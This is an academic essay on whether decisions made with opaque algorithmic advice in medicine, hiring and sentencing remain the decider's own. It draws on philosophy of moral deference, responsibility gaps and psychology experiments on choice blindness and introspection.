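A doctor who never finds the exceptions can still get 90 patients right by deferring, ten more than she would alone. Ferreira has this kind of benefit in mind when arguing, in *Inscrutable processes*, that inscrutable guidance need not undermine a person's agency. Ferreira separates knowing what guidance requires from knowing the reasons behind it. If someone asks you to close the door, you need to know which door they mean and how the latch works. But if you don't know that they want to stop a draught, you might close the door and then open a window. A person with both kinds of knowledge is a knowing conformer, while one who knows only what to do merely conforms.

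Mere conformity can succeed because there is often more than one way to reach the same end. Ferreira calls this the alternative method model and illustrates it with a child in a kitchen. The practice is keeping safe, and the end is not getting burnt. The "privileged" method is to avoid the stove because it is hot, a reason that explains why staying away is worthwhile. The alternative method is to avoid it because the child's parents said so. That reason has nothing to do with heat, but the method works as long as the parents base their instructions on the danger.

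The same structure applies to a bank manager deciding on a business loan. The privileged method is to establish that the business is likely to repay. The alternative is an algorithm that compares the application with those of past borrowers, perhaps using details such as customer reviews that a person couldn't easily weigh. If the algorithm's classifications are right often enough, the bank can go on making good loans even though nobody can explain how the algorithm classifies applicants.

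Ferreira calls such arrangements divisions of deliberative labour and thinks they are everywhere. Courts, for example, sometimes adopt another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning, because they don't feel competent to judge the issue. Ferreira admits that one can in principle ask people for their reasons, but notes that many human decisions, such as those party officials make behind closed doors, are hardly more open to scrutiny than an algorithm's. If people never conformed without understanding why, they could achieve only what they understood well enough to do alone. They would also find it harder to learn, since nobody could take part in a practice until they had mastered it.

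Ferreira concedes that mere conformity is second-best, mainly because someone who doesn't know the reasons for guidance can't reliably extend it to new cases. A bank manager who notices that the algorithm uses customer reviews can't tell how much weight they deserve. If he wrongly believes the reviews are decisive, he is worse off than if he had noticed nothing, because he will make mistakes with confidence.

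Algorithms can extrapolate badly as well. Some programs for diagnosing skin cancer learned to associate cancer with a ruler in the photograph, because doctors more often place rulers next to lesions that turn out to be cancerous. Where police stop members of a minority more often than other people, they find contraband on more of them, even if members of the minority are no more likely to carry it. A system that learns from the records of those stops will recommend more searches of the same group.

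Ferreira's defence assumes that the process reliably reaches a worthwhile end, and Ferreira thinks only outcomes can test this. One objection is that conforming to a bad process might be worse than having none. Ferreira replies that people without the relevant understanding would probably have failed anyway. That may be true of a small child near a stove, but it isn't true of the doctor. If the model's real accuracy were 70%, her patients would be worse off than if the hospital had never bought it.

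Agency in Ferreira's sense also differs from ownership. Ferreira shows that people can accomplish more by following guidance they don't understand. But the child who stays away from the stove only because her parents told her to is carrying out their decision at least as much as her own. The doctor is better placed because she knows what the treatment is for and has evidence that the advice usually works. Ferreira allows that understanding comes in degrees, and the doctor has more of it than the child. She would have much less if she also relied on the model to tell her which goals were worth pursuing.

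### Why moral deference seems worse

Most people see nothing odd in taking an expert's word that a mushroom is poisonous, but taking an expert's word that eating meat is wrong seems stranger. In an example from Alison Hills (2009), Eleanor enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend and accepts the answer that it is wrong. Even if Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, Hills thinks she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to reach the right conclusion in similar cases. If she refuses a steak, she does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills thinks we have good reason to aim at moral understanding instead of deferring.

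David Enoch (2014) replies that our efforts to think for ourselves may harm other people. When war breaks out, Enoch gets caught up in the nationalist mood of his country, Israel, and regrets it weeks later. His colleague Alon reaches the sober view at once. If Enoch has to vote during the next conflict, and has good reason to think that Alon is more likely to be right, he should adopt Alon's opinion. Insisting on his own would mean accepting a higher risk of wronging people.

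Jonathan Knutzen takes a position between these. He agrees with Enoch that we should defer when we have to act, the stakes are high and someone else is clearly better placed to judge. If you must decide whether to withdraw life support, for instance, it would be reckless to ignore a better judge for the sake of your own moral development. But he doesn't think every small risk of wrongdoing requires us to defer. The fact that someone else would raise your children better is not a decisive reason to hand them over.

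Knutzen argues that moral deference seems worse because dividing intellectual labour makes less sense in ethics than in science. Ordinary adults can't check a physicist's work, but they understand ideas such as fairness and cruelty, so the gap between them and any moral expert is smaller. They must also live by moral rules and blame one another for breaking them. He imagines a society that requires people to hop on one foot at bus stops and shuns anyone who refuses, although nobody knows why. Even people who accept such a rule are only halfway insiders to it. Someone who fills in her moral views by deference will also be less able to apply them to new cases.

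These problems build up over time, so Knutzen is less troubled by a single act of deference than by a lasting habit. Someone who accepts a friend's moral verdict in an emergency can think it through afterwards. Eleanor's deference would be worse if she never thought about the ethics of eating meat again.

### Which kind of advice an algorithm gives

An estimate that a drug has a 30% chance of working is a factual claim, and a doctor who accepts it is much like someone who trusts an expert about mushrooms. The recommendation "treat" also depends on how much harm is worth risking for a cure. If she accepts it without further thought, she defers on both the factual question and the moral one. In other fields the moral part is larger. A prediction that a prisoner has a 20% chance of reoffending is factual, but a recommendation to refuse parole also requires a view about how long to detain someone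 for something he will probably not do.

Eleanor knows that she has asked a moral question, but the doctor may think her own question is medical. The doctor may also defer to the same weighting of benefits and harms several times a day for years, which is the kind of lasting deference that worries Knutzen.

Enoch's argument doesn't help the doctor much here. He trusts Alon because he has repeatedly come to agree with him after calmer reflection, and this is evidence about Alon's moral judgement. The model's success rate is not evidence of this kind, because what counts as a success already depends on somebody's weighting of benefits and harms. If the doctor asked only for the probability, she would be deferring only on the factual question.

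### What access is worth beyond accuracy

Suppose that two models are each right 90% of the time, but only one displays the actual grounds for its advice. A doctor reads those grounds for every patient but never gets better at spotting errors. If they concern only the chance that a drug will work, it is hard to see what she gains from reading them. She also relies on a machine to measure lactate, and nobody thinks her decisions are less her own because she can't explain its chemistry. Understanding the model's grounds might still help her when the model breaks down or an unusual patient arrives, but the gain would be in the accuracy of those later decisions.

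She gains more from learning the grounds if they include a judgement about what matters. She might discover that the model counts a week in hospital as a serious harm, and disagree. She could then decide whether to keep acting on the developers' standard, although the discovery wouldn't make her more accurate by that standard, because she disagrees with the standard itself.

Raz's exception also applies differently to the doctor and the patient. The doctor is treating somebody else, so she can hardly insist on deciding unaided if more of her patients will come to harm. The patient may reasonably care more about making the choice himself than about making the best one. Knutzen includes whether to undergo chemotherapy, along with whether to marry, among the questions on which deference seems problematic. A patient deciding about chemotherapy needs to know how likely it is to work, what it might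 do to him and what will happen if he refuses, though he doesn't need to understand a neural network. A doctor can't tell him these things if the algorithm's only output is "treat".

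## Arguments about deciding with an opaque algorithm

A doctor who defers to an opaque model may make better decisions than she would alone, but several philosophers think she loses something. Karlan thinks the doctor risks acting against her own values. Others argue that she can't be fully responsible for the decision, that she lacks knowledge she needs, or that she no longer has skilled control of her work. Each loss would give her a reason to want the model's operative grounds, but it is less clear that she needs them to avoid the loss.

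### Acting against one's values

In the first of Karlan's four hiring cases, Hallie receives more than 250 applications for an entry-level job. She wants to hire someone qualified and to treat every applicant fairly. A program picks out 15 applications, she chooses six people from these, and the person she hires does well. But the program may have discarded equally good applicants because it associated some feature of their résumés with poor performance. If so, Karlan counts Hallie's decision as inauthentic because it went against her commitment to fairness, though she can't tell this from her new employee's success.

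As with the amended version of Frankfurt's test, evaluative access would help Hallie find out whether her decision fits her values, but it isn't part of what makes the decision fit. Karlan even thinks general knowledge about algorithms, such as the results of fairness audits, will often be enough for an authentic decision, although such knowledge can't confirm that a particular program matches Hallie's values.

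Karlan identifies four features that make inauthentic decisions more likely: the decision is complex, the algorithm contributes a good deal but leaves the choice to a person, the algorithm is opaque, and the person knows little about such algorithms. A busy doctor with new software is often in this position.

The four features help less with Karlan's two cases about careers. Georgia, a graduate student in philosophy, is deciding whether to go to law school and wants to see a representative range of opinion first. In one case, a group of law schools has secretly paid Google's parent company to favour articles that advise philosophy students to apply. Georgia reads them and starts studying for the entrance exam. In the other case, nobody has paid, and the search engine shows her the same articles because it predicts she will find them useful.

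Karlan doesn't want to treat the ordinary search and the rigged one alike. But the two cases are the same in the complexity of Georgia's decision, how much she relies on the search engine, how opaque it is, and how much she knows about it. In both, she also fails to see a range of opinion. The difference must lie in what the law schools did, perhaps because Georgia is also committed to not letting interested parties steer her. That is an objection to manipulation, and it would apply equally to a careers adviser whom the law schools had bribed.

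Opacity also matters little in the case of Dahlia, the doctor whose unconscious patient turned out not to want aggressive treatment. The program predicted the patient's wishes from those of similar people, and this patient was an exception. Dahlia could have checked every step of a fully transparent program and still got the same wrong answer. Karlan accepts that facts the decider had no way of knowing can make a decision inauthentic. Without that assumption, Hallie's decision would be authentic whenever she couldn't have detected the bias. But if such facts count, even full access to an algorithm's grounds can't guarantee authenticity.

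Buijsman and colleagues add that accounts like Karlan's take the decider's present values for granted, even though an algorithm may have helped form them. They suggest that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. This requirement concerns access to her own mind, so a doctor could meet it by reviewing her past decisions, even if the model remains opaque.

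### Advisers who can answer questions

Hallie's human assistant gave away his bias when she questioned him, whereas the software company kept its method secret. Karlan generalizes from these cases that people can answer for their advice, but an algorithm can't provide an explanation unless someone designed it to.

The cases make human advisers look better than many are, because this assistant knows why he chose those résumés and says so. Another might hide his bias, or sincerely believe that he had judged on merit. Ferreira makes a similar point about party officials who decide in private. Hallie also became suspicious before she asked any questions, because she noticed the names and colleges on the assistant's list. She could have looked through the program's 15 résumés in the same way. The program may even be easier to test than a person in one respect, although it can't answer questions.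 Hallie could take a résumé that it rejected, change only the name, and submit it again. Researchers test employers by sending them identical résumés under different names, but an assistant who saw the same résumé twice in one afternoon would probably notice.

Still, with the program Hallie has to guess which feature to change, while a candid assistant might mention a reason that had never occurred to her. *Critical Engagement*, a paper on transparency in healthcare, argues that if a model gave its reasons, doctors could assess them as they would a colleague's and revise their own opinions, which would improve their judgement. Hallie can also demand an apology from her assistant. With a program, she would have to find a person responsible for what it did, and there may not be one.

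### A disagreement the manager cannot settle

Andreas Matthias (2004) used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which an automated system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of April, a Black woman whom a company's automated hiring system ranks last because of her race and gender. If a manager had rejected her for that reason, she could have blamed the manager. But the system's developers may have had no way to foresee this result. They may even have built the least biased system possible, in which case they did nothing wrong. April is then like someone harmed by a natural disaster, although people set up and ran the system. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make the final decision in most high-stakes cases, except where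 there is too little time.

Giving Herbert the final decision doesn't close the responsibility gap by itself. Baum and colleagues hold that people are responsible for an action under a description only if they are in a position to know that the description fits. The man who pumped water to the house didn't know that he was poisoning the guests. Likewise, if Herbert reasonably trusts an accredited system, he doesn't know that he is discriminating against April, so he is responsible only for rejecting her. If he learned that the system had relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he might realise that the college was historically Black and suspect discrimination.

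This argument supports a narrower conclusion than the strong thesis that ownership requires evaluative access. Herbert rejected April and can answer for that, even without an explanation. He may also be responsible for taking a risk if, as in a fuller version of the case, he knows that such systems can have hidden biases. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend is to blame for endangering others even if she doesn't know that a car is coming. Similarly, Herbert could be to blame for risking discrimination even if he didn't know he was discriminating, provided he could have done something about the risk.

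In the fuller version, Herbert has also read the top ten applications himself and put April among the best three. She has more relevant experience than most and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language, and has worked abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be faulty or biased, or it may have found that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues think that either choice would be arbitrary. They conclude that he isn't directly responsible for the decision, because he can't guide it by his goal of finding the best candidate.

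According to one argument, Herbert faces a dilemma when an opaque system advises him. If they agree, its recommendation is pointless because he would have made the same choice anyway. If they disagree and his own reasons aren't conclusive, its opacity undermines his responsibility.

But agreement can be useful. In the earlier example, the doctor is right 80% of the time and the model 90%. They agree on 74 patients in 100 and are right about 72 of them, so when they agree, the doctor can be 97% confident instead of 80%. That might be enough to spare the patient a painful biopsy. When they disagree, the model is right 69% of the time, so following it isn't arbitrary. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that track records can sometimes settle a disagreement, but add that the two records may be equally good and that in hiring a record may be hard to establish.

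That is a fair point about hiring, since companies rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done. Suppose Herbert and the system each decide only whether to keep considering an applicant, each is right for 80% of applicants, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, each is right half the time, so Herbert might as well toss a coin. But that doesn't mean he isn't responsible for the result. A doctor who has to choose between two drugs that seem equally good is responsible for her choice. Herbert could also interview April and ask how long she plans to stay.

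An explanation would still let Herbert question the reasons for a recommendation, which a track record couldn't. If he learned that the system had marked April down because people like her soon leave, he could ask whether that should matter to the company, which might prefer two excellent years from an employee to ten mediocre ones. For this, the explanation would have to report the information that actually contributed to the recommendation, as Baum and colleagues require, and current methods may not do that.

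### Being right by luck

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a doctor can lack knowledge even when a reliable system gives him a correct prediction. In their example, an opaque AI system predicts a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but AI systems sometimes malfunction, he cannot check whether its output is correct, and the stakes are high. They conclude that if his belief is true, it is true by luck, and that nobody can know something by luck.

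They support this with safety, the philosophical principle that someone knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose you look at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. Your belief is true, but you would have been wrong if you had looked a few minutes later, so you don't know the time. Schmidt and colleagues use a version they call Safety* and argue that, relative to the doctor's own perspective, his belief could easily be false.

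The argument has to depend on the doctor's perspective because a reliable system is not much like a stopped clock, which is right only by luck. If the system is in good order and seldom fails, then in an ordinary sense the doctor could not easily have been wrong, though he can't rule out a fault. But he can't rule out a fault in the machine that measures lactate either, and we usually say that he knows a patient's lactate level. Presumably this is because technicians regularly test the machine with samples whose lactate content they know. If other people's checks can give him knowledge in that case, they might also do so for a predictive model he doesn't understand.

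Predictions about cancer are harder to check. A recurrence may take years to appear, and a relapse in a patient with an estimated risk of 20% doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. The developers would need to follow hundreds of patients to find out whether about a fifth of those with that estimate relapsed.

It is also unclear how much knowledge a decision requires. Doctors often start antibiotics before they know which infection a patient has, because they know enough about the probabilities to see that waiting would be worse, and these decisions are still their own. If a doctor using an opaque system doesn't know that a patient is at high risk, he should not tell her flatly that she is. He can tell her what he does know, which is that a system with a good record rates her as high risk.

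### A duty to evaluate one's reasons

Babushkina also thinks that true beliefs based on an AI system's output are largely a matter of luck, but her main concern is what the decider should do about it. Most discussions of responsibility, she says, ask whom to blame after something has gone wrong. Someone who thinks only about blame might adopt the animal that the classifier labels a dog, prepared to accept the guilt if it turns out to be a wolf and hurts her children. A responsible person would try to avoid bringing home a wolf in the first place. She should adopt the animal only if it is a dog, so she needs a good reason to believe that it is one. Her only evidence is the classifier's output, so Babushkina thinks she has a duty to evaluate that output.

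Babushkina doubts that the output is a good reason, and points out that it guarantees the truth no more than a coin toss does. That comparison seems too quick, since experts don't guarantee the truth either, and a source that is right 90% of the time usually deserves more weight than a coin. But a 90% record can be worthless, as the wolf example shows. Suppose a shelter has 90 dogs and ten wolves and photographs them all on grass. The classifier identifies wolves by the snow in the picture, so it labels all 100 animals as dogs. It is right 90% of the time, but the adopter learns nothing from its output, because anyone could do as well by calling every animal a dog without looking.

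The doctor should have the same worry about her model. If 90% of all patients with these symptoms do better with the drug, the word "treat" adds nothing to what she already knew. If only half of them do, the word is strong evidence. She can look up that figure without learning anything about the model's grounds, just as the adopter can ask whether the developers tested the classifier on wolves without snow. A person can therefore fulfil much of Babushkina's duty by learning how a model was tested. *The Allure of Simplicity*, a paper on machine learning in medicine, takes a similarly practical view, treating opacity as a problem insofar as it might prevent a model from working well in new settings, or doctors and models from making good decisions together.

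Babushkina says that when there is no way to check an output, one should either refrain from acting or accept that one is taking a risk. Leaving a dog at the shelter for another week may do little harm, but a patient may die if the doctor refrains from treating him. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy and knowledge, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with those of the systems, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it. If there is time, a doctor can often use a system's advice and also check it. Karlan describes a doctor who uses an opaque program to suggest a first diagnosis and then does extensive tests of her own.

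### Warning signs instead of explanations

Buijsman and colleagues argue that the lack of signs that a system may be failing threatens a decider's competence. They explain this in terms of metacognition, a person's ability to monitor and control her own thinking. A skilled doctor works quickly on routine cases and slows down when something seems wrong. If a model returns "treat" in the same way for patients it handles well and badly, nothing will seem wrong to her. She then relies on it too much or too little, and can't tell which of her decisions serve her aims. Over time, she may also lose the skills she would need to spot its errors unaided.

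She could recover much of this competence without an explanation of any particular output. Software can detect when a patient is very different from those in the training data and warn her that the model may be unreliable for that patient. It can also draw her attention to facts that the model ignores. NarxCare, a system that predicts whether someone asking for opioids may be addicted to them, screens their whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A note that some of the prescriptions came from a vet would give the doctor a good reason to disregard a high score, even if she didn't know how NarxCare had calculated it.

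Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that such warnings still need empirical testing. Warnings about unusual patients would also miss errors that affect ordinary ones. Patients who miss appointments are common in the hospital's records, so the software would give no warning when missed appointments counted against them in the model. Doctors who were warned too often would soon learn to ignore the warnings. And a doctor warned that an estimate may be inaccurate still wouldn't know that the developers had weighed benefits against side effects differently than she would.

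Buijsman and colleagues also want people and AI systems to do separate work, so that people don't spend time correcting a machine that seldom fails. They cite a breast cancer screening study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), in which one radiologist and one AI system, working independently, replaced the usual two radiologists. If either found something suspicious, the woman went to hospital for further tests. This arrangement was more efficient and detected a larger share of cancers. The radiologist's reading is clearly her own, since the system doesn't influence it. But if only the system finds something, the woman has further tests because of a rule, and the decision seems to belong to the people who adopted the rule.

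### Responsibility by assignment

Doctors sometimes have little freedom to reject an algorithm's advice. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises are labelled overprescribers and may lose their licences or be prosecuted. Yet a doctor who gives in to this pressure still signs the prescription. Åke Elden (2026) argues that institutions assign responsibility where the preconditions for it are missing. A hospital could easily do this by requiring a signature from someone who has neither the time to examine a recommendation nor any real power to refuse it. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who calls such people "moral crumple zones". They are there to absorb the blame, as the front of a car absorbs the damage in a crash.

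A signature is weak evidence that a decision belongs to the person who signed. Laws that require human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, can ensure that a person oversees the algorithm, but someone still has to give her the time and authority to disagree with it.

Institutions can also have good reasons to hold people responsible for things they couldn't control. Baum and colleagues mention laws that make a car's registered keeper pay for the damage it causes, so that the victim is compensated without anyone having to claim that the keeper did something wrong. Such liability is different from owning a decision. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes being the author of an action, and liable for it, from having a duty of care and from having to justify one's conduct to others. A hospital can give a doctor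 a duty of care for every patient who receives a model's advice, and she could use that duty as grounds for demanding an audit, but the hospital can't make her the author of a choice she didn't make.

*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats moral responsibility as a role within a system of people and machines, which can distribute it among both. This may describe a modern hospital better than the idea that one doctor is responsible for everything. But a doctor whose role is to approve prescriptions can perform it by clicking "accept" all night, so having the role doesn't make the decisions hers in any demanding sense. Sharing responsibility for April's rejection among many people and machines also risks leaving no one who feels obliged to answer her.

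### When the machine is right

Susienka thinks that a judge who merely reported a program's conclusions would wrong the defendants, even if the program always recommended the sentence that expert judges would have chosen. In her view, some decisions are so important that a person has to endorse them, aware of what they will mean for the individual, and feel their seriousness even when they are correct. She calls this bearing the moral weight. Without it, defendants don't receive the respect that people are owed simply as human moral agents, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect. The judge loses something too, because she stops exercising her own capacity for moral judgement.

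Susienka argues that an AI system can't bear the weight of deciding, since it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, especially where the person deciding already has duties to them, as doctors and judges do.

A person seems able to bear the weight of a decision without understanding the algorithm that informed it. A doctor might know what chemotherapy will do to a patient's next few months, talk it over with him, judge that it is worth trying, and be troubled if it goes badly. She bears the weight of that decision even if an opaque model estimated his chances. Another doctor might understand every item on a paper scorecard and tell his patients the result by form letter, without bearing that weight. Susienka requires the decider to take up a conclusion and endorse it as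 her own, and someone can do that without knowing how a program reached it. In practice, though, Susienka expects that people with the power to overrule an AI system would seldom do so, and she doubts that having a person sign the paperwork is enough to protect anyone's dignity.

She also objects that algorithms assess people using statistics about others, and she says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This can't be right as it stands. A patient considering an operation would want to know whether 90% or 10% of similar patients survived it, and human doctors rely on such figures all the time. Her complaint is more convincing if it is about attention. A program uses only the information in its data, whereas a judge who listens to a defendant may learn something that nobody thought to record.

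*Black-box assisted medical decisions* makes a related argument that proper medical care includes being able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation, and that doctors who rely on a black box without understanding its reasons compromise their respect for the patient's dignity. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* describes a slightly weaker expectation, that doctors be able to trace the steps that led to a diagnosis or at least reconstruct them afterwards. With an opaque model, a doctor who reconstructs the steps may only be reciting textbook indications to her patient. She would show him more respect by telling him which parts of the decision rest on the software and which on her own judgment.

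Susienka's argument is meant to hold even if people and machines would reach the same conclusions, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy is worth giving up to have a human decide. If judges decided 80 cases in 100 correctly and a program decided 90 correctly, insisting on human judges would mean ten more wrong decisions in every 100. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she would let public debate settle which decisions need a human being. She wouldn't stop people from choosing an AI judge, as they might in a country whose courts have a history of bias. But a defendant can make that choice only if somebody tells him that a program is available and how well it has done in cases like his.

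## Experiments on whether people know the grounds of their own choices

Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people know why they decide as they do. Objections to opaque algorithms often assume that people who decide without one do know. If the psychologists are right, the problem that a doctor's own hunches pose for the strong thesis extends to most decisions. Defenders of the thesis must then either find a reason to exempt choices made without an algorithm or accept that people own very few of their choices.

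### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. In a larger study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also tended to favour the one on the right.

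In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as which detergent came to mind. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

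People can also credit influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made it more moving. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same.

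Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices largely as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice. Such an explanation is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

They admit that they picked these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so we can't infer from the experiments how often people are wrong in ordinary life. (They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations.) Most of the experiments also compare groups, which makes it hard to say that any particular person was mistaken. If 10 students in 100 would say "Tide" without the word pair and 20 do so with it, about half of those 20 would have said it anyway, so a student who says he thought of Tide because his mother uses it may be right.

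The stockings avoid this problem, since no difference in quality could have produced anyone's choice. But that also makes them an odd test, because shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair and something irrelevant had to determine their choice. The nightgowns did differ, so a shopper who overlooked the effect of position could still have been right that she liked the fabric.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might know that she compared the stockings, thought the last pair felt softest and chose it, without knowing why it felt softest. This distinction may answer the sceptics, but it helps the strong thesis less, because the position of the stockings was still one of the operative grounds of her choice and she didn't know that.

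### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individual people giving false explanations for their choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 120 people chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including everyone who later said they had noticed something, the detection rate was at most 26%, and it was no higher when the two faces looked less alike.

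Some participants justified their choice by features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Those features can't have been their reason. Psychologists use the term confabulation for giving a false explanation that one sincerely believes.

Independent raters found participants' explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations of real ones. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that we need an argument for believing an explanation is truthful. The similar ratings are weak evidence for this, since false memories can be as vivid as true ones. Some participants gave explanations that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as praising the smile when the woman in the swapped photo was not smiling, so their original reasons had not entirely disappeared.

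Later studies have repeated the effect, known as choice blindness. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) report a second experiment, in which 80 participants detected about 27% of swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* lists similar results for tastes, smells, sounds and moral attitudes. But it also reports evidence, partly from pupil size, that people may detect some swaps without reporting them. Forgetting doesn't seem to fully explain the effect, because people who miss a swap can still recall their original choice fairly accurately, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

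Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, moved the experiment to a computer, where 80 people chose a face by dragging a cursor to it. They accepted 77% of swapped faces. In another condition, the software pulled the cursor to the wrong side of the screen but displayed the face they had wanted. They rejected that face in 59% of trials, with high confidence. People seem to judge what they chose partly by where their hand was going. If so, a doctor may feel that a decision was hers partly because she clicked the button herself.

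It is less clear what choice blindness shows about whether people know their reasons. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, compare two interpretations, one of which is that people are mistaken about what they chose. Someone can be wrong about which face she picked even if she knew exactly what she liked about it when she picked it. The experimenters never compared her stated reasons with the real reasons for her real choice. The choices may also have had little basis. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident confabulation to decisions for which people have only weak internal evidence, and a preference formed in a few seconds between two strangers' photographs could easily be such a decision.

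### Better questions and better measurements

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 students but interviewed each of them for 17 to 45 minutes about one of the swapped choices. The interviewer took them back to the moment when they saw the photographs and asked what they looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided, but not why they had chosen a face. One student described holding the first face in mind and laying it over the second like a tracing. After these interviews, participants detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%), compared with 16 of 48 (33%) when the interviewer only asked for their reasons.

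The comparison changed more than the style of questioning, however. Students in the long interview described their choice while the photograph lay face down, whereas the others explained theirs while looking at the wrong face, which may have encouraged them to confabulate. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped, although the researchers checked the transcripts for hints about the faces. Someone who has spent half an hour recalling a face will probably notice if she is then shown a different one. Noticing the swap shows that she remembers which face she chose, but her account of how she chose it could still be wrong.

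The best recent evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), in which 723 people made 100 choices each, either between homes to rent or between films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. The researchers calculated from the choices how much weight each person had given to each feature, and compared this with the weight the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. The 147 decision scientists who predicted the result for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

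Participants might have inferred their weights by looking back at their choices, as anyone else could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed the same choices to another 421 people and paid them to estimate the weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This suggests that people know something about their own choices that observers don't, though that knowledge might come partly from memories of earlier choices.

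Morris and colleagues also criticise older studies of this kind for assuming that everyone weighs all the features in the same way. Only 40% of their participants did so. The rest took shortcuts, such as going by a single feature, and someone who looked only at size and said so could have appeared mistaken in an older study. But their own experiment made self-knowledge fairly easy, because participants could see the features on the screen and had instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing. Even so, some did worse than chance. The researchers didn't test whether participants would notice an irrelevant influence, such as which home was on the left.

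These results conflict less with Nisbett and Wilson's than they first appear to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people give accurate explanations when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and the size of a home is both. They disagree with Morris and colleagues mainly about where the accuracy comes from. A doctor deciding without a model may likewise know that she gave lactate a lot of weight and age only a little, but not realize that she was more cautious because her last patient had died.

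Russell (2017) suggests in *Self-Opacity, Human Agency, and Ethics* that we often know what we are doing and why in simple cases, but that our motives are often unclear to us when our values and our picture of ourselves are at stake. The experiments don't settle whether this is true, since few of them involve choices that participants would remember a year later.

A defender of the strong thesis can therefore say that evaluative access, and with it ownership, comes in degrees. Most unaided decisions are then largely the decider's own, because she knows many of her grounds and can judge them. A doctor who sees only the model's output, "treat", has no access to the model's grounds. The defender no longer has to say that people own almost none of their decisions, but must give up the idea that a decision is simply one's own or not.

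### Doris on agency without self-knowledge

The philosopher John Doris, in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), gives up the requirement of self-knowledge instead. He argues against a picture of people as "autonomous individuals engaging in reflective deliberation funded by accurate self-awareness", in words that Russell quotes. If agency required this kind of deliberation, we could seldom be confident that anyone was exercising it, because almost any choice might have had a cause that the person would not accept as a reason. The shoppers, for example, would not have accepted that a pair of stockings was better because it was on the right.

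Doris holds that people exercise agency when what they do expresses their values, and that they often manage this by explaining themselves to one another, even if the explanations are inaccurate. Suppose a woman says she volunteers at a food bank because she cares about hunger, but she first went because a friend was going. She keeps volunteering after the friend has left, partly because of the explanation she gave. It was false at first, but it helped her live by something she values.

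If Doris is right, not knowing the grounds for a model's advice doesn't by itself stop a doctor's decisions from being her own. It matters more whether the treatments she gives express what she cares about. The model that favours patients who keep their appointments is still a problem. When it changes who gets the drug, the result doesn't express her values, and discussing her decisions can't correct this if nobody knows it is happening. On Doris's view, her ignorance is excusable, but she has a reason to support audits.

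### The double-standard argument

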